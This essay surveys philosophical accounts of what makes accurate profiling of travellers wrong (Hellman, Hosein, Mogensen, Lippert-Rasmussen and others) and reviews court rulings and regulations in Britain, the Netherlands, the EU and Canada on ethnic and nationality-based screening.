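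In the airport example, group A could gain slightly overall. If the two groups fly on the same planes, group A receives a tenth of the $71 million benefit, or about $7 million. Its members also undergo 400,000 more checks than they would under equal scrutiny. If the ordinary nuisance of a check is worth $10, those extra checks cost the group $4 million, leaving a gain of about $3 million before counting the hurt of being singled out. Spread over the group's 500,000 checks, that is about $6 each, so group A gains only if the hurt is less than that per check. A profile that causes $50 of hurt per check would be well worthwhile for travellers as a whole but a clear loss for group A.

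Lever's point about existing injustice would reduce the limit further. If harm to people who already suffer from racism counts double, for example, the figure for travellers as a whole falls from $142 to $71. Economists sometimes use weights like this, but the size of the weight is a moral judgment that no survey of travellers can settle, and people who disagree about profiling are likely to disagree about it too.

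Risse and Zeckhauser suggest compensation as another way to make an unequal burden acceptable. Police would pay everyone they screened but did not arrest, and the rest of the public would share the cost. The two note that airlines could spread the cost by raising fares. In the example, paying $20 to each of the million passengers checked would add 20 cents to the cost of a trip. The payment would compensate people well for lost time and less well for humiliation, and Risse and Zeckhauser recognise that some might find the offer insulting.

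Averages also don't show how often officers stop some people. Between 1991 and 2000, New Jersey troopers stopped Elmo Randolph, a black dentist who drove a gold BMW to work, more than fifty times, though by his account he never received a ticket. Risse and Zeckhauser accept that someone like Randolph may gain nothing from profiling, and they would ask him to bear it only where reducing crime was especially urgent. They also suggest an electronic card that would show that police had already checked him. PreCheck does something similar for travellers who apply, can prove who they are and can pay the fee.

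Williams (2010), in *Risse and Zeckhauser on Racial Profiling*, questions whether profiling is justified whenever the harm it prevents outweighs the burden it imposes. He imagines a society in which platinum blondes are disproportionately associated with some social problem, and argues that profiling them could be implausible even if it reduced the problem. Platinum blondes have no history of oppression comparable to that of black Americans, so if profiling them still seems wrong, background racism can't be the whole explanation. A utilitarian could answer that the policy seems wrong only because people doubt that it would work, or because the problem isn't serious enough, whereas a bomb on an aircraft is serious.

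Risse and Zeckhauser do not judge profiling only by weighing the harm it prevents against the burden it imposes. They think a government that pejoratively discriminates against people, meaning that it treats a group in a way that keeps it oppressed, does something close to attacking them, while a government that merely fails to prevent a crime does not. If profiling were discrimination of this kind, they say, the right not to undergo it would be stronger than other people's right to protection, and no number of detections would make up for it in the ordinary way. Their defence therefore needs the claim that profiling only expresses an existing oppression and doesn't add to it, which Lever rejects.

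## What might make accurate profiling wrong

Lever and her opponents disagree about how much hurt profiling adds in a society that is already racist. To test whether anything else is wrong with profiling, philosophers consider unalloyed profiling, an idealised kind that is accurate, unprejudiced and effective. Whatever is wrong with the ideal case is probably wrong with real cases too. Mogensen adds that unalloyed profiling could still take place in an unjust society, such as a country with centuries of racism behind it, and several objections depend on that history.

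Philosophy 247's podcast interview *With Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen*, a Danish philosopher of discrimination, starts with airport officers who stop young men of Middle Eastern appearance but not elderly white women travelling with their grandchildren. This seems both rational and offensive. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks that profiling is necessary and pervasive, and that only some kinds are objectionable. A good account of what makes some profiling offensive should therefore not imply that an insurer commits a grave wrong by charging young drivers more.

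### Judging people as individuals

A common complaint is that profiles fail to treat travellers as individuals, because they judge people by the conduct of others in their group instead of their own. On this view, it is unfair to search an innocent traveller in group A who has done nothing suspicious because of the group's record, even if the group's base rate really is higher. Randall Kennedy, the Harvard law professor who wanted airports to search everybody, thinks public authorities should not rely on racial generalisations even in part.

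People generalise all the time without seeming to wrong anyone, which makes it difficult to say why accurate profiling would be wrong. In Harvard Magazine, Schauer suggests that anyone would rather have a retired federal judge than a former used-car salesman as an investment adviser. Binns mentions an employer who turns down a smoker because smokers are supposedly less productive on average. The smoker may find this unfair, but few people would compare it to racial discrimination.

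Schauer replied to the complaint that even a job test generalises from other people's scores. The philosopher Wilfried Hinsch goes further in *Differences That Make a Difference* (2022), arguing that all knowledge of a person is partly knowledge of how similar people behave. Even trusting a colleague who has always been honest means generalising from past actions to future ones. On this view, asking not to be judged by your group is close to asking not to be judged by your past, and nobody could follow that as a general rule. Hellman, in *Classification and Fair Treatment*, also calls the line between individual inquiry and group generalisation illusory.

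But the two demands differ. If officers search a man because he smuggled cigarettes last year, they are generalising from something he did, whereas if they search him because other men from his country smuggled cigarettes, he could have done nothing to prevent it. The two inferences may be equally reliable. So the complaint still holds if it is about responsibility and not about generalising as such, and Mogensen bases his own account on that version.

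Hinsch also accepts a more modest duty to individuals, based on Aristotle's idea that a fair person makes exceptions when a sound rule gives the wrong result. Under this duty, officers shouldn't act on an accurate profile if they know, or could easily find out, that it is wrong about a particular passenger. For example, it would be unfair to search a transit passenger again because she fits the profile if officers searched her thoroughly an hour ago and she hasn't left the secure area. Officers may still profile passengers they know little about.

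Hinsch thinks that profiles are also less fair when they find only a few of the guilty, because those few can complain that others like them went free. In the airport example, a million random checks on 100 million trips would miss at least 95 per cent of attackers, however officers divided the checks between the groups. By this measure, equal scrutiny and the profile are both very unfair. This seems a weak objection to either, since the people complaining would be attackers whom officers had caught.

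### Demeaning treatment

Hellman (2008) argues in *When is Discrimination Wrong?* that drawing distinctions between people is wrong when it demeans any of them. On this account, to demean someone is to express, while having power over them, that they are less worthy of concern and respect than others. What a distinction expresses depends on context and convention, so sorting people by a trait that marks a historically mistreated group is more likely to be demeaning. For example, a law that sends Black passengers to the back of a bus demeans them, while a law that refuses driving licences to children under 16 does not demean anyone.

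Airport officers have power over passengers because they can delay them or keep them off a flight. If many people in a country already associate Muslims with terrorism, selecting Muslims for searches may therefore express more than a statistical judgement. In a later essay that Mogensen quotes, Hellman argues that racial profiling of Black Americans also expresses the idea that Black people are criminals by nature, because it matches a familiar stereotype. On this view, neither the accuracy of the profile nor the officers' good intentions are a defence.

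In a review of Deborah Hellman's *When Is Discrimination Wrong?*, the philosopher Stephen Kershnar objects that demeaning someone isn't wrong in itself. He thinks an act wrongs a person only if it infringes their rights, for instance over their body or property, or perhaps if it treats them unfairly. He imagines a custom in which Black men tip their hats to white men but not the reverse. Everyone takes part voluntarily and nobody disapproves, and he finds it hard to see whom the custom wrongs.

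Hellman could answer that people have equal worth and so have a claim to equal respect. Kershnar expects this answer and doubts it adds anything to existing theories of rights and fairness. But if a state ran two identical waiting rooms, one for each race, and kept each race out of the other's room, this would be an injustice to Black travellers even though the restrictions were the same on paper, apparently because of what the separation expressed. An airport search is also an easier case for Hellman than hat-tipping. The search already intrudes on someone's body and belongings, so she only needs to show that a demeaning message makes it harder to justify.

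Hellman's theory depends heavily on what a search expresses, which is difficult to establish. She thinks the correct interpretation is the one people would reach in ideal conditions for judging, and that the profiled group's feelings don't settle it. According to Kershnar, Hellman's book leaves those conditions largely unexplored. The theory gives little help if, after an attack, one person sees a nationality profile as contempt for a whole people and another sees it as a hurried response to an intelligence report.

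Binns cites Hellman's book for the claim that, for the sake of solidarity, no group should be "over-examined", even if base rates differ. The book's theory supports the point about base rates, since it does not treat accuracy as a defence. It gives less support to the rest of the claim, because its test is whether a distinction expresses something demeaning, and not whether it affects solidarity or selection rates. Unequal search rates would pass this test if they demeaned nobody. Officers could also search 1 per cent of every group and still demean one group by searching its members in public and everyone else in private.

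Hellman's essay on profiling after September 2001, *Classification and Fair Treatment*, supports Binns even less. She proposes that courts weigh the burden on the people a profile picks out against the benefit to society as a whole, so a large enough benefit could justify unequal search rates. Binns therefore goes beyond Hellman in arguing that the objection to demeaning treatment requires equal scrutiny, and that argument works only where being searched more often is itself demeaning.

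### A reasonable sense of inferior status

The philosopher Adam Hosein (2018) asks what members of a profiled group can infer about their government. He holds that a just state must give equal weight to everyone's rights and interests and do enough to assure people that it does. People have a "sense of inferior political status" if they believe that the state substantially discounts their group's interests. This is an injustice if the evidence available to them justifies the belief.

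Hosein gives two reasons why such a belief matters. It discourages people from using their rights. For example, Black and Muslim Americans who distrust the police are less likely to report crimes against themselves. It also alienates people from the state, because they come to see policing as something done to them for the benefit of others.

The requirement of reasonableness rules out some grievances. Some Christian groups in the United States feel subjugated because they can't give their symbols the most prominent place in courthouses. Hosein thinks they have no complaint of injustice, because a government that refuses to favor them over others has given them no evidence of inferior status.

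Hosein argues that profiling would give two American groups good evidence that they have inferior political status, for different reasons. Black Americans have evidence from many parts of government over a long period, including police brutality, harsher punishments for the same crimes, and politicians' failure to do much about segregated schools and housing. Americans who are Arab, Middle Eastern, Muslim or South Asian have mostly not lived apart from other Americans, and their evidence is more recent and comes largely from the security agencies. The FBI used "community outreach" events to spy on mosques, and the New York police tapped families' phones without warrants. In 2014 only 30 per cent of white Americans were confident that an Arab American would be suitable for an important government role.

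The comparison shows that a group can have a reasonable complaint without being as disadvantaged as Black Americans. Both groups also have unusually close contact with the police or security agencies, so each can reasonably judge its standing with the whole state by how those agencies treat it.

Given this background, someone in either group could conclude from a profile that officials are acting on a stereotype. Even a government with accurate figures would struggle to disprove this, because arrest figures partly reflect whom the police searched before. Or they could conclude that officials may have their figures right but are too willing to use ethnicity as a "negative proxy", a stand-in for a bad trait, whatever the harm to the group. Hosein argues that these groups have good reason to see each search as part of a series, in reply to the possible objection that an airport search is like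 a short quarantine, unfair to those it affects but soon over.

One objection is that only the history behind profiling makes it wrong, so the complaint should be about the history and not the profile. Hosein replies that segregated facilities expressed contempt only because of the racism around them, but they still greatly damaged the relationship between Black Americans and the state.

Hosein also allows that security might matter more than the injustice, but only if the benefit is very large and there is no less unjust way to get it. He thinks the second condition is almost never met, because officials can do more random screening instead. This is plausible for an airport that can hire staff, since the extra checks needed in the airport example would take only seconds per trip on average. If the number of checks is fixed, random screening catches fewer attackers than profiling, and it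 is less clear that the second condition fails.

Hosein concedes that the case against profiling would be much weaker if these groups had good reason to trust the state. He therefore objects to profiling people who lack that reason. One advantage of random checks is that the public can verify them more easily, by comparing each group's share of searches with its share of travellers. But this works only if someone collects the data, and the authorities often haven't, as the history of CAPPS and the Customs searches showed.

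### A small wrong in a large pattern

Mogensen thinks that accounts based on harm can't fully explain why people object to profiling, because many would still object if it were secret. People who hold the opposite view, that racial profiling is unjust in itself, have to explain why few people mind when police look for a white serial killer. Mogensen combines two principles to address both problems.

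The first principle describes something that is wrong "pro tanto", which means wrong unless stronger reasons outweigh it. An official wrongs someone in this way by treating them worse than others if:

1. the official does so partly because of a judgment about what the person merits, and bases that judgment on a trait of theirs;
2. the official has enough reason to believe that the person is not responsible for having the trait;
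3. the official also has enough reason to believe that the person is not responsible for the trait's being used in this way.

Guilt is relevant to what someone deserves from the police, and nobody is responsible for their race or for what other members of it do, so racial profiling meets all three conditions. Casting a Black actor as a Black character doesn't meet them all, because the director isn't using race to judge talent. Searching for a South Asian mugger based on a victim's description doesn't meet the third condition, because if the man the police stop is the mugger, he is responsible for their looking for someone like him.

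This principle alone applies equally to too many cases. It implies, for example, that an insurer is slightly unfair to a young man when it charges him more than a young woman for car insurance. Mogensen accepts that, but needs something else to explain why racial profiling is so much worse.

The second principle says that people have more reason to avoid an act if they have reason to believe it will form part of a pattern of similar acts that together cause something terrible. Mogensen uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Many torturers each turn a dial once, and each turn raises the current to a victim by an amount too small to feel, but together the turns cause agony. Each torturer still seems to act wrongly. Mogensen argues that, in the same way, a search that would be a minor unfairness on its own becomes a serious wrong when it contributes to the oppression of a group.

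Small differences in treatment can add up at airports. Suppose one person in group A and one in group B each fly ten times a year for ten years. Under the even split, the person in group A can expect five checks and has a 99 per cent chance of at least one. The person in group B can expect about half a check and has a 43 per cent chance of at least one. But the pattern Mogensen describes is much wider, and includes injustices in housing, work and policing.

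Racial profiling adds to a pattern of injustice to a group, not just to one person. If the injustice were only to individuals, it would be hard to explain why an insurer who charges a Black man more for being male isn't adding to the same wrong as police who stop him for being Black. Mogensen argues that people suffer racial oppression as members of a race, and the insurer would charge a white man the same.

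Some philosophers reject the second principle because they doubt that many acts can do harm together if each does none alone. A more direct worry for airports is that a group may not yet face a pattern of such acts. Hinsch objects to theories that define discrimination in terms of groups that already suffer from it, because such theories can't explain how discrimination begins. If prejudice against Arab Americans was fairly mild before September 2001, as a reader told Risse and Zeckhauser, the first airport searches added to a much weaker pattern than police stops of Black drivers did.

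Mogensen's principle can partly answer this, because it covers expected future burdens as well as past ones. Officials in late 2001 had good reason to expect that searches, surveillance and public suspicion would continue and reinforce one another. Hinsch's own alternative doesn't depend on history. He holds that a practice is wrongful discrimination if its combined effects burden some people unreasonably, even after giving their interests at least equal weight. His example is being checked at airports more often, and more unpleasantly, than others. But deciding whether a burden is unreasonable means weighing it against the security gained, which is the problem discussed in the last section.

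Mogensen allows that large enough benefits might outweigh the wrong of profiling. *Disambiguating the Wrongs of Racial Profiling in Policing*, a recent reply to three Canadian legal scholars, takes a similar view. It accepts that racial profiling by police is generally wrongful discrimination, but denies that this always settles whether the practice is justified overall.

### Facts that a society could have changed

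The accounts so far take the difference in base rates as given, but Lippert-Rasmussen asks why it exists. He writes, in a passage Binns quotes, that "statistical facts are often facts about how we choose to act". If profiling Black Americans works, that may be partly because of what the white majority does or fails to do. The majority must then justify letting the difference continue before it can use it to justify searches.

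Mogensen notes that Lippert-Rasmussen connects this argument to a test devised by the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who asked whether an argument for a policy still works when particular people put it to those who will be harmed by it. A kidnapper can truthfully say that children belong with their parents and that he will return a child only for a ransom. This doesn't justify the ransom, because he is the one keeping the child. A majority that allows a minority to stay poor, and then cites the resulting crime as a reason to search members of that minority, is in a somewhat similar position.

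The comparison is weaker at airports. Many passengers had no part in causing the difference in base rates, and some come from other countries or belong to the profiled group. An attack would kill them regardless of who was to blame for the attacker's motives. Officials can also argue that they can't end poverty in time to protect current flights. Lippert-Rasmussen's point doesn't refute these arguments, but it does mean that a society can't rely on searches alone if it could also reduce the difference at its source.

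The strength of this point also depends on why the groups differ. It is strongest when a state's own injustice has made smuggling more common in one of its minorities, and weaker when a foreign organisation recruits attackers for reasons the state did not create and could not easily change.

In *Evidence Without Injustice*, Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025) turn a similar idea into a test for algorithms. They compare two systems that both send more police patrols to the same minority neighbourhoods. One predicts crime from historical records, and the other uses evenly spaced cameras to locate crimes that people have just reported. The predictive system seems less fair. To explain why, they ask whether the evidence would still be useful in a similar world without the relevant injustice. Cameras would still show where a crime was happening, but old crime records might predict little if there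 had been no segregation or deliberate neglect of minority areas.

If evidence fails this test, officials should be more cautious about using it for punitive purposes, such as sending more patrols or restricting people's liberty. They may have more reason to use it to help, for example by paying for street lighting. A forecast based on crowds passes the test, because pickpockets would probably still work in crowded stations in a just society.

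Loi and colleagues also use the comparison to criticise Hellman's more recent idea of "compounding injustice", that relying on evidence shaped by an earlier wrong can make that wrong worse. They argue that this applies equally to the cameras, because injustice helped cause the crimes the cameras record. Their own, narrower test is whether the evidence needs injustice to be evidence at all.

The test gives different results for different parts of an airport profile. Suppose smugglers pay cash to avoid leaving a record, while many innocent members of group A pay cash because banks refuse them accounts. Without the banks' discrimination, cash would be a better warning sign, because fewer innocent people would use it. Paying cash therefore passes the 2025 test, although it fails the earlier test by the same three philosophers, which asked whether an innocent person's risk would change if they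 belonged to another group. Membership of group A fails the 2025 test if job discrimination is the only reason for the group's higher smuggling rate.

An obvious objection is that nobody knows what would happen in a world without these injustices. Loi and colleagues answer that officials need reasonable confidence, not certainty. Officials may be able to reach that confidence about smuggling. But there have been so few attacks on aircraft that officials can hardly estimate group base rates in the actual world, let alone in a more just one.

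### Testing the accounts on hard cases

The five accounts give different results when the details of a profile change. In this table, the secret profile and the machine both select members of a disadvantaged ethnic minority, and the majority holds political power.

| Is the profile wrong? | Secret | By age or sex | Of the majority | By nationality | Run by a machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual treatment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
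| Demeaning treatment (Hellman) | Disputed | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes | Yes |
| Inferior status (Hosein) | No | Rarely | No | For members of the society | Yes |
| Cumulative injustice (Mogensen) | Yes | Slightly | Slightly | Often | If officials know the traits |
| Preventable facts (Lippert-Rasmussen) | Yes | Sometimes | Rarely | Sometimes | Yes |

The objection that profiling fails to treat people as individuals applies equally to every generalisation, so it can't explain why ethnic profiles trouble people more than others do. It would also apply to profiling a passenger who pays cash and checks no bags, if officers judge that passenger by what similar travellers have done.

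Hosein's account has the most trouble explaining why secret profiling would be wrong. If nobody can learn of a profile, nobody can infer an inferior status from it. Mogensen thinks Hellman's account has the same problem, because it is unclear how a covert practice could convey an insult. Hellman could reply that, on her view, people can be wrong about what a practice expresses. For example, an official who circulates a contemptuous memo expresses contempt even if its targets never read it. This reply is harder to apply to a secret line of code that nobody means as an insult.

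Secret profiling would still cause extra searches, which innocent people might find frightening or humiliating even if they didn't know the reason. Mogensen doubts that this fully explains the objection to secret profiling. He imagines a state that starts requiring drivers to signal when they change lanes. Black drivers are less used to such a rule, so police stop them more often, but few people would call the new law as unjust as racial profiling. A ban on carrying powders onto aircraft could also lead to more searches of people from a country where travellers often pack spices.

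These examples count against the view that unequal search rates are always wrong. They count less against Binns, who objected to unequal rates that result from a prediction, because a ban on powders involves no prediction about any group.

On most of these accounts, profiling by age or sex is less objectionable. Men are not an oppressed group, so profiling them is only slightly unfair on Mogensen's view and, on Hosein's, gives them no good reason to feel they have inferior status. Lippert-Rasmussen's argument might apply in part, if a society could raise boys to be less violent. In practice, a profile is more likely to pick out young men of a particular origin than men in general. Mogensen leaves open whether injustices that depend on a combination of traits form their own pattern or belong to the pattern for each trait.

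Cases of profiling a majority show that a group's power matters more than its size to whether profiling it is wrong. When police looked for a white sniper around Washington in 2002, few people other than Lever saw a serious injustice. Hosein explains that the American state has no history of discounting white men's interests. Under apartheid, Black South Africans were the majority, but the state denied most of them the vote. Hellman, Hosein and Mogensen would all have had strong reasons to condemn a profile that targeted Black South Africans. Profiling Williams's platinum blondes, the imaginary group from the last section, would wrong them only slightly on Mogensen's view.

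Accounts of what makes profiling wrong disagree more about nationality than about the other cases. After September 2001, the US Department of Justice interviewed thousands of men who had arrived in the previous two years from countries where al Qaeda was present. Gross and Livingston report in *Racial Profiling Under Attack* that some people attacked the programme as racial profiling and others defended it as proper police work.

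Few people choose their first nationality, so Mogensen's first principle usually applies. Under the second, the wrong is worse if the profile adds to the oppression of an ethnic group. For Hellman, it matters whether people understand the nationality as a stand-in for a group they despise.

Hosein's account concerns what a state owes to members of its own political community, and a Nigerian tourist changing planes in Amsterdam isn't a member of the Dutch one. Dutch citizens of Nigerian descent could still complain if officers selected them too, or if they reasonably saw the profile as a judgment on people like them. The tourist would need another argument, which is a gap in the account because foreign visitors are among the people a nationality profile affects most.

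Religion raises a similar difficulty for Mogensen, because some people may be responsible for their beliefs. He suggests he could drop the second condition and keep the third. But ordinary behavioural profiles would then also be slightly unfair to travellers who couldn't have known that paying cash would attract attention. He is willing to accept this, because such travellers are not usually victims of a wider pattern of injustice.

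Other theories hold that discrimination is wrong because of the decision-maker's contempt or ill will. These theories are hard to apply to an algorithm, which, as Binns points out, has neither. The wrong would then have to lie with people, such as designers who deliberately built in a bias or negligently ignored one, or officials whose prejudiced decisions became the training data. A carefully built and accurate system might involve none of these.

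On the accounts in the table, profiling can be wrong without malice. Hellman doesn't think intention decides whether an act is demeaning, and Hosein asks what people can infer about the state that chose to use the system. The causes of a difference in base rates are the same whether an officer or a computer relies on that difference.

Mogensen's first principle is harder to apply, because it refers to an official's reasons and beliefs. If officials know that the system uses ethnicity or a proxy for it, they are responsible for acting on that judgment. If the system has learned a rule that nobody can interpret, it is less clear that any official has judged the passenger by a trait at all. Mogensen could answer that officials should find out which traits the system relies on before they use it, but his principle as it stands doesn't require this.

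Hinsch is more optimistic about machines. He argues that because people program computational profiles explicitly, they can in principle monitor and control them more easily than an officer's intuition. This is a fair point about written rules that auditors can read, but it is less reassuring at airports, where governments usually keep the rules secret. It also doesn't remove the objections that apply even to an accurate profile.

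## What the law says about true group statistics

Philosophers can ask whether a profile would be wrong even if it were accurate. Courts have faced nearly the same question, because governments often defend unequal checks by saying that the group they check more breaks the rules more often. British, Dutch and EU judges have mostly rejected this defence for ethnic groups. Canadian and American law are more open to it, and almost every legal system is more lenient about distinctions based on nationality than those based on ethnicity.

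### Roma passengers at Prague airport

In July 2001 the British government posted immigration officers at Prague airport to question passengers before they boarded flights to the United Kingdom. It wanted to stop people who planned to claim asylum on arrival, and the vast majority of Czech asylum seekers were Roma. The European Roma Rights Centre and six Czech Roma took the government to court, and the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled on the case in 2004.

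The officers did not record passengers' ethnicity, so the only figures came from the centre. One of its staff, himself Roma, watched most UK flights on 51 days between January and April 2002. He saw officers turn away 68 of 78 Roma passengers (87 per cent) and 14 of 6,170 others (0.2 per cent). They took 80 per cent of the Roma aside for a second interview, compared with less than 1 per cent of everyone else.

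The centre also sent two young women with similar incomes, spending money and travel plans. Officers let the non-Roma woman through after five minutes. They questioned the Roma woman for longer, asked her to confirm things they had accepted from the other woman without checking, and refused her.

The government said its officers had not discriminated, and that refusal rates differed because Roma were more likely to seek asylum. Two of the three Court of Appeal judges accepted that officers were more suspicious of Roma, but thought they were reacting to potential asylum seekers and not to Roma as such. The third, Lord Justice Laws, disagreed. He said the officers had "applied a stereotype; though one which may very likely be true", and that the law did not permit this.

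The House of Lords agreed with Lord Justice Laws. Lady Hale, who gave the main speech on discrimination, reasoned that officers chose which passengers to treat more sceptically by whether they were Roma. That made the treatment unlawful, however good the officers' reasons. She said the law's purpose was to have each person treated as an individual and not assumed to be like the rest of their group.

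British law applied this principle only to certain traits, such as race and sex, so it did not forbid all generalisation. An insurer could still generalise about smokers.

Hale also pointed out that officers could easily make the mistake of thinking that if all asylum seekers were Roma, all Roma must be asylum seekers. Suppose 20 of the 78 Roma passengers had planned to claim asylum and no other passengers had. Every asylum seeker would then have been Roma, but at least 48 of the 68 Roma whom officers refused would not have planned to claim asylum.

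The Lords did not require equal refusal rates. Hale said the gap was objectionable only if officers had wrongly refused some Roma or wrongly admitted some others, and nobody knew whether they had. Lord Carswell said officers must investigate everyone in the same way until something about an individual gives them reason to go further. Officers could follow that rule and still question a larger share of Roma, so the ruling doesn't require Binns's equal scrutiny.

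The ruling also left an exception in place. Parliament had allowed ministers to authorise immigration officers to discriminate by nationality or by ethnic or national origin, and a 2001 authorisation listed Roma. The government said its Prague officers were not using the authorisation, so the Lords did not have to decide whether it would have protected them. Official instructions allowed discrimination by nationality only where statistics or intelligence showed that people of that nationality had broken immigration law, but officers needed no such evidence for the listed ethnic groups. The Equality Act 2010, which replaced the law in the case, kept a similar exception.

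### Direct and indirect discrimination

The officers' conduct at Prague was direct discrimination, which means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. Hale explained that British law allows almost no justification for it. Indirect discrimination happens when an organisation applies the same requirement to everyone but one group is much less likely to meet it. Her example was a heavy-lifting test that more men than women would pass. An employer may use the test if the job involves heavy lifting, but may not assume that a particular woman is too weak.

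Because of this distinction, courts may treat two screening policies differently even if both select the same share of each group. In an earlier example, checking a quarter of passengers with late one-way tickets meant checking 5 per cent of group A and 0.56 per cent of group B. If group A is an ethnic group, officers who reached those rates by looking at ethnicity would be discriminating directly. Officers who looked only at tickets would at most be discriminating indirectly, and could defend the rule by showing that late one-way tickets are a useful warning sign in themselves.

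A true group statistic can therefore lawfully influence screening, but only through a neutral rule that has its own justification. Someone who cares only about how many innocent people in each group are searched may find the distinction between neutral and ethnic rules arbitrary. It makes more sense on Mogensen's view, because travellers have more control over how they book than over their ethnicity. However, an official who wants to select an ethnic group can try to evade the law by looking for a ticket rule that selects the same people.

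### The Dutch border police

Most European countries belong to the Schengen area and do not routinely check passports at the borders between them. The Dutch border police, the Royal Marechaussee, may still stop passengers arriving from other Schengen countries to look for people without a right to stay. They may check at most a third of the flights on a route each month, and only some of the passengers on each flight.

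In April 2018, Dutch border police using a profile of Nigerian money smugglers pulled a Black Dutch traveller out of the line at Eindhoven airport. He, another traveller and three organisations, including Amnesty International, sued the state.

The state said that officers never selected anyone by ethnicity alone, and that they used ethnicity only when it was necessary, when they had objective information about a particular kind of illegal migration, and in combination with other signs. In 2021 the District Court of The Hague accepted this. It thought appearance could sometimes be an objective indication of a person's origin. It also thought the police had no good alternative, because checking whole flights would amount to a forbidden border control and random checks would be much less effective.

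The Court of Appeal of The Hague, in *Amnesty Netherlands c.s. v The State of the Netherlands* (2023), overturned that decision. It applied a "but for" test, which asks whether officers would have selected the same person if everything except their race had been the same. The state had argued that officers used race only when necessary. The court reasoned that race could be necessary only if it changed whom officers selected, so it was decisive whenever they used it. Under European Court of Human Rights case law, nothing can justify a difference in treatment based to a decisive extent on ethnicity.

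Under this reasoning, even an accurate ethnic profile cannot be both useful and lawful. Adding ethnicity to a profile can improve it only by changing who is selected, and using ethnicity is unlawful if it does so. But the judges had also described a middle category, in which race makes a difference without being decisive and a state may justify using it with "very weighty reasons". If every use that makes a difference is decisive, it is hard to see what could fall into that category.

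The judges also considered what would happen if race had not been decisive. They found that the state had not shown that appearance reveals anything about nationality, which is a legal status, and had given no figures for how often officers' guesses were right. Their demand for evidence was reasonable, but they went too far in concluding that race is not a suitable indicator of nationality. If a flight from Rome carried 180 passengers, 20 of them Black, and the only Nigerians on board were 4 of those 20, a Black passenger would be nine times as likely to be Nigerian as a passenger picked at random. Appearance would then be evidence of nationality, but officers who assumed that every Black passenger was Nigerian would be wrong about 16 of the 20.

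The state cited a pilot study in which the checks became completely ineffective when officers stopped acting on information. The judges answered that officers could still use information about routes, behaviour and travelling companions. The state had to show that race in particular was necessary, and it had not submitted the study's results.

The judges also gave weight to the harm, finding that the policy made Dutch citizens who aren't white feel like second-class citizens. This is close to Hosein's account of why profiling is wrong. The court prohibited the state from selecting anyone for these checks wholly or partly by race. The state did not appeal, so the ban is final.

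### The EU ruling on passenger data

In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the automated targeting of air passengers under the 2016 directive on passenger name records. A Belgian human rights group had challenged the Belgian law that implemented the directive. The court upheld the directive, but only by interpreting it narrowly.

The directive says that the criteria for flagging passengers may "in no circumstances" be based on race, ethnic origin, religion and several other traits. The judges took this to cover indirect discrimination too, so even neutrally worded criteria must not put people with those traits "at a particular disadvantage".

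Read literally, this ruling comes closer to Binns's equal scrutiny than any other in this section. A criterion that flagged one ethnic group nine times as often as another would seem to violate it, even if the first group's base rate really were nine times as high. But the judges did not say how large a disadvantage has to be to count, or whether a good security reason could excuse it. They also allowed criteria based on how people prepare for and make their journeys, where experience links that conduct to serious crime. It is therefore unclear whether a rule about one-way tickets bought late would be lawful if it mostly affected one ethnic group.

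The directive forbids officials to process booking data that reveal a passenger's race or religion, so they can't calculate selection rates for those groups from the records. CAPPS had the same problem.

The judges did not object to running everyone's data through the system on flights between the EU and other countries. They said that leaving out some categories of people or places of origin would make the checks easier to get around. A similar argument for random selection is that it stops an organisation from sending someone whom officers never check. On flights within the EU, a country may process everyone's data only while it faces a real terrorist threat. Otherwise it has to limit this to particular routes, travel patterns or airports and be able to justify the choice.

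An official must review every match, because so many are wrong. The official must discard a match if it doesn't raise a reasonable suspicion about that person, or if there is reason to think the result is discriminatory. A group statistic alone could hardly ever meet this standard. If officers expect one smuggler in every 20 people who match a rule, they still need something that sets this passenger apart from the other 19.

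The judges ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria or weightings without human review. They reasoned that it might be impossible to explain why such a system had flagged a passenger, which would make the official's review pointless and leave the passenger unable to challenge the result. *The Grand Gala of PNR Litigations* (Kuşkonmaz, 2023) calls this a "de facto ban on machine-learning algorithms", a firmer reading than Verfassungsblog's.

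Officials do not have to show passengers the criteria while handling their case, but passengers must be able to understand how the criteria work well enough to decide whether to sue. If they sue, the judge must be able to examine the criteria, and so must the passenger unless state security is at risk. This is a much stronger check than American passengers had under CAPPS, whose factors were secret.

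### ETIAS and the AI Act

The EU's travel authorisation system, ETIAS, uses group statistics openly. Travellers who don't need a visa will have to apply online before their trip, and the EU planned to open the system in the last quarter of 2026. The 2018 regulation that created ETIAS provides for an algorithm that compares applicants with risk indicators. Officials build these partly from statistics showing that a specific group of travellers has an abnormal rate of overstaying or being refused entry.

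ETIAS indicators may combine age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation. They cannot be based on race, colour, ethnic origin, language or religion, among other traits. Officials can't refuse an application just because it matches an indicator, and a national office must assess each case individually. EU law therefore allows ETIAS officials to scrutinise an applicant more closely because of a correct generalisation about their nationality, but not to decide the application on that basis alone.

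The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the tools themselves. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use only a profile or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. AI systems that authorities use to assess the security or migration risk of individual travellers count as high-risk under the Act, so they are subject to requirements such as human oversight, record-keeping and checks on data quality. As adopted, the Act gives large EU databases, including ETIAS, until the end of 2030 to comply.

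The act may matter less for passenger targeting than it seems, because its definition of AI is not meant to cover systems that only follow rules written by people, and the 2022 judgment pushes governments towards such rules. Where the act does apply, it could help with the missing data, since it lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive information such as ethnicity, under strict conditions, to find and correct bias.

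### Canada's review of its targeting rules

Canadian law requires a government to prove that its generalisation is sound. Under the Canadian Human Rights Act, an agency that treats people worse because of a protected trait must show a genuine justification. Under the constitution's Charter of Rights, it must show that the measure serves an important aim, is rationally connected to that aim, limits equality as little as possible, and does more good than harm. Protected traits include age, sex and national or ethnic origin.

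NSIRA, the national security watchdog, used these tests in its review of how the border agency picks out air passengers. It found that officers treated passengers differently partly because of their age, sex and origin. Some supposedly behavioural indicators, such as travelling on a passport, were so broad that they hardly narrowed the selection. The agency's automated rules for national security, called scenarios, focused disproportionately on one type of passenger, whose description the government removed from the public version of the review. Each scenario had its own indicators, so officials who reviewed the scenarios one at a time could miss their combined effect.

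NSIRA examined the evidence for 12 scenarios and found adequate justification for only one. For four, the information was more than five years old. For nine, the agency could not find some of the documents it cited. Four had no evidence that anyone matching the indicators had ever broken the rules, and one relied on a speculative newspaper opinion piece. Some scenarios had more than one fault.

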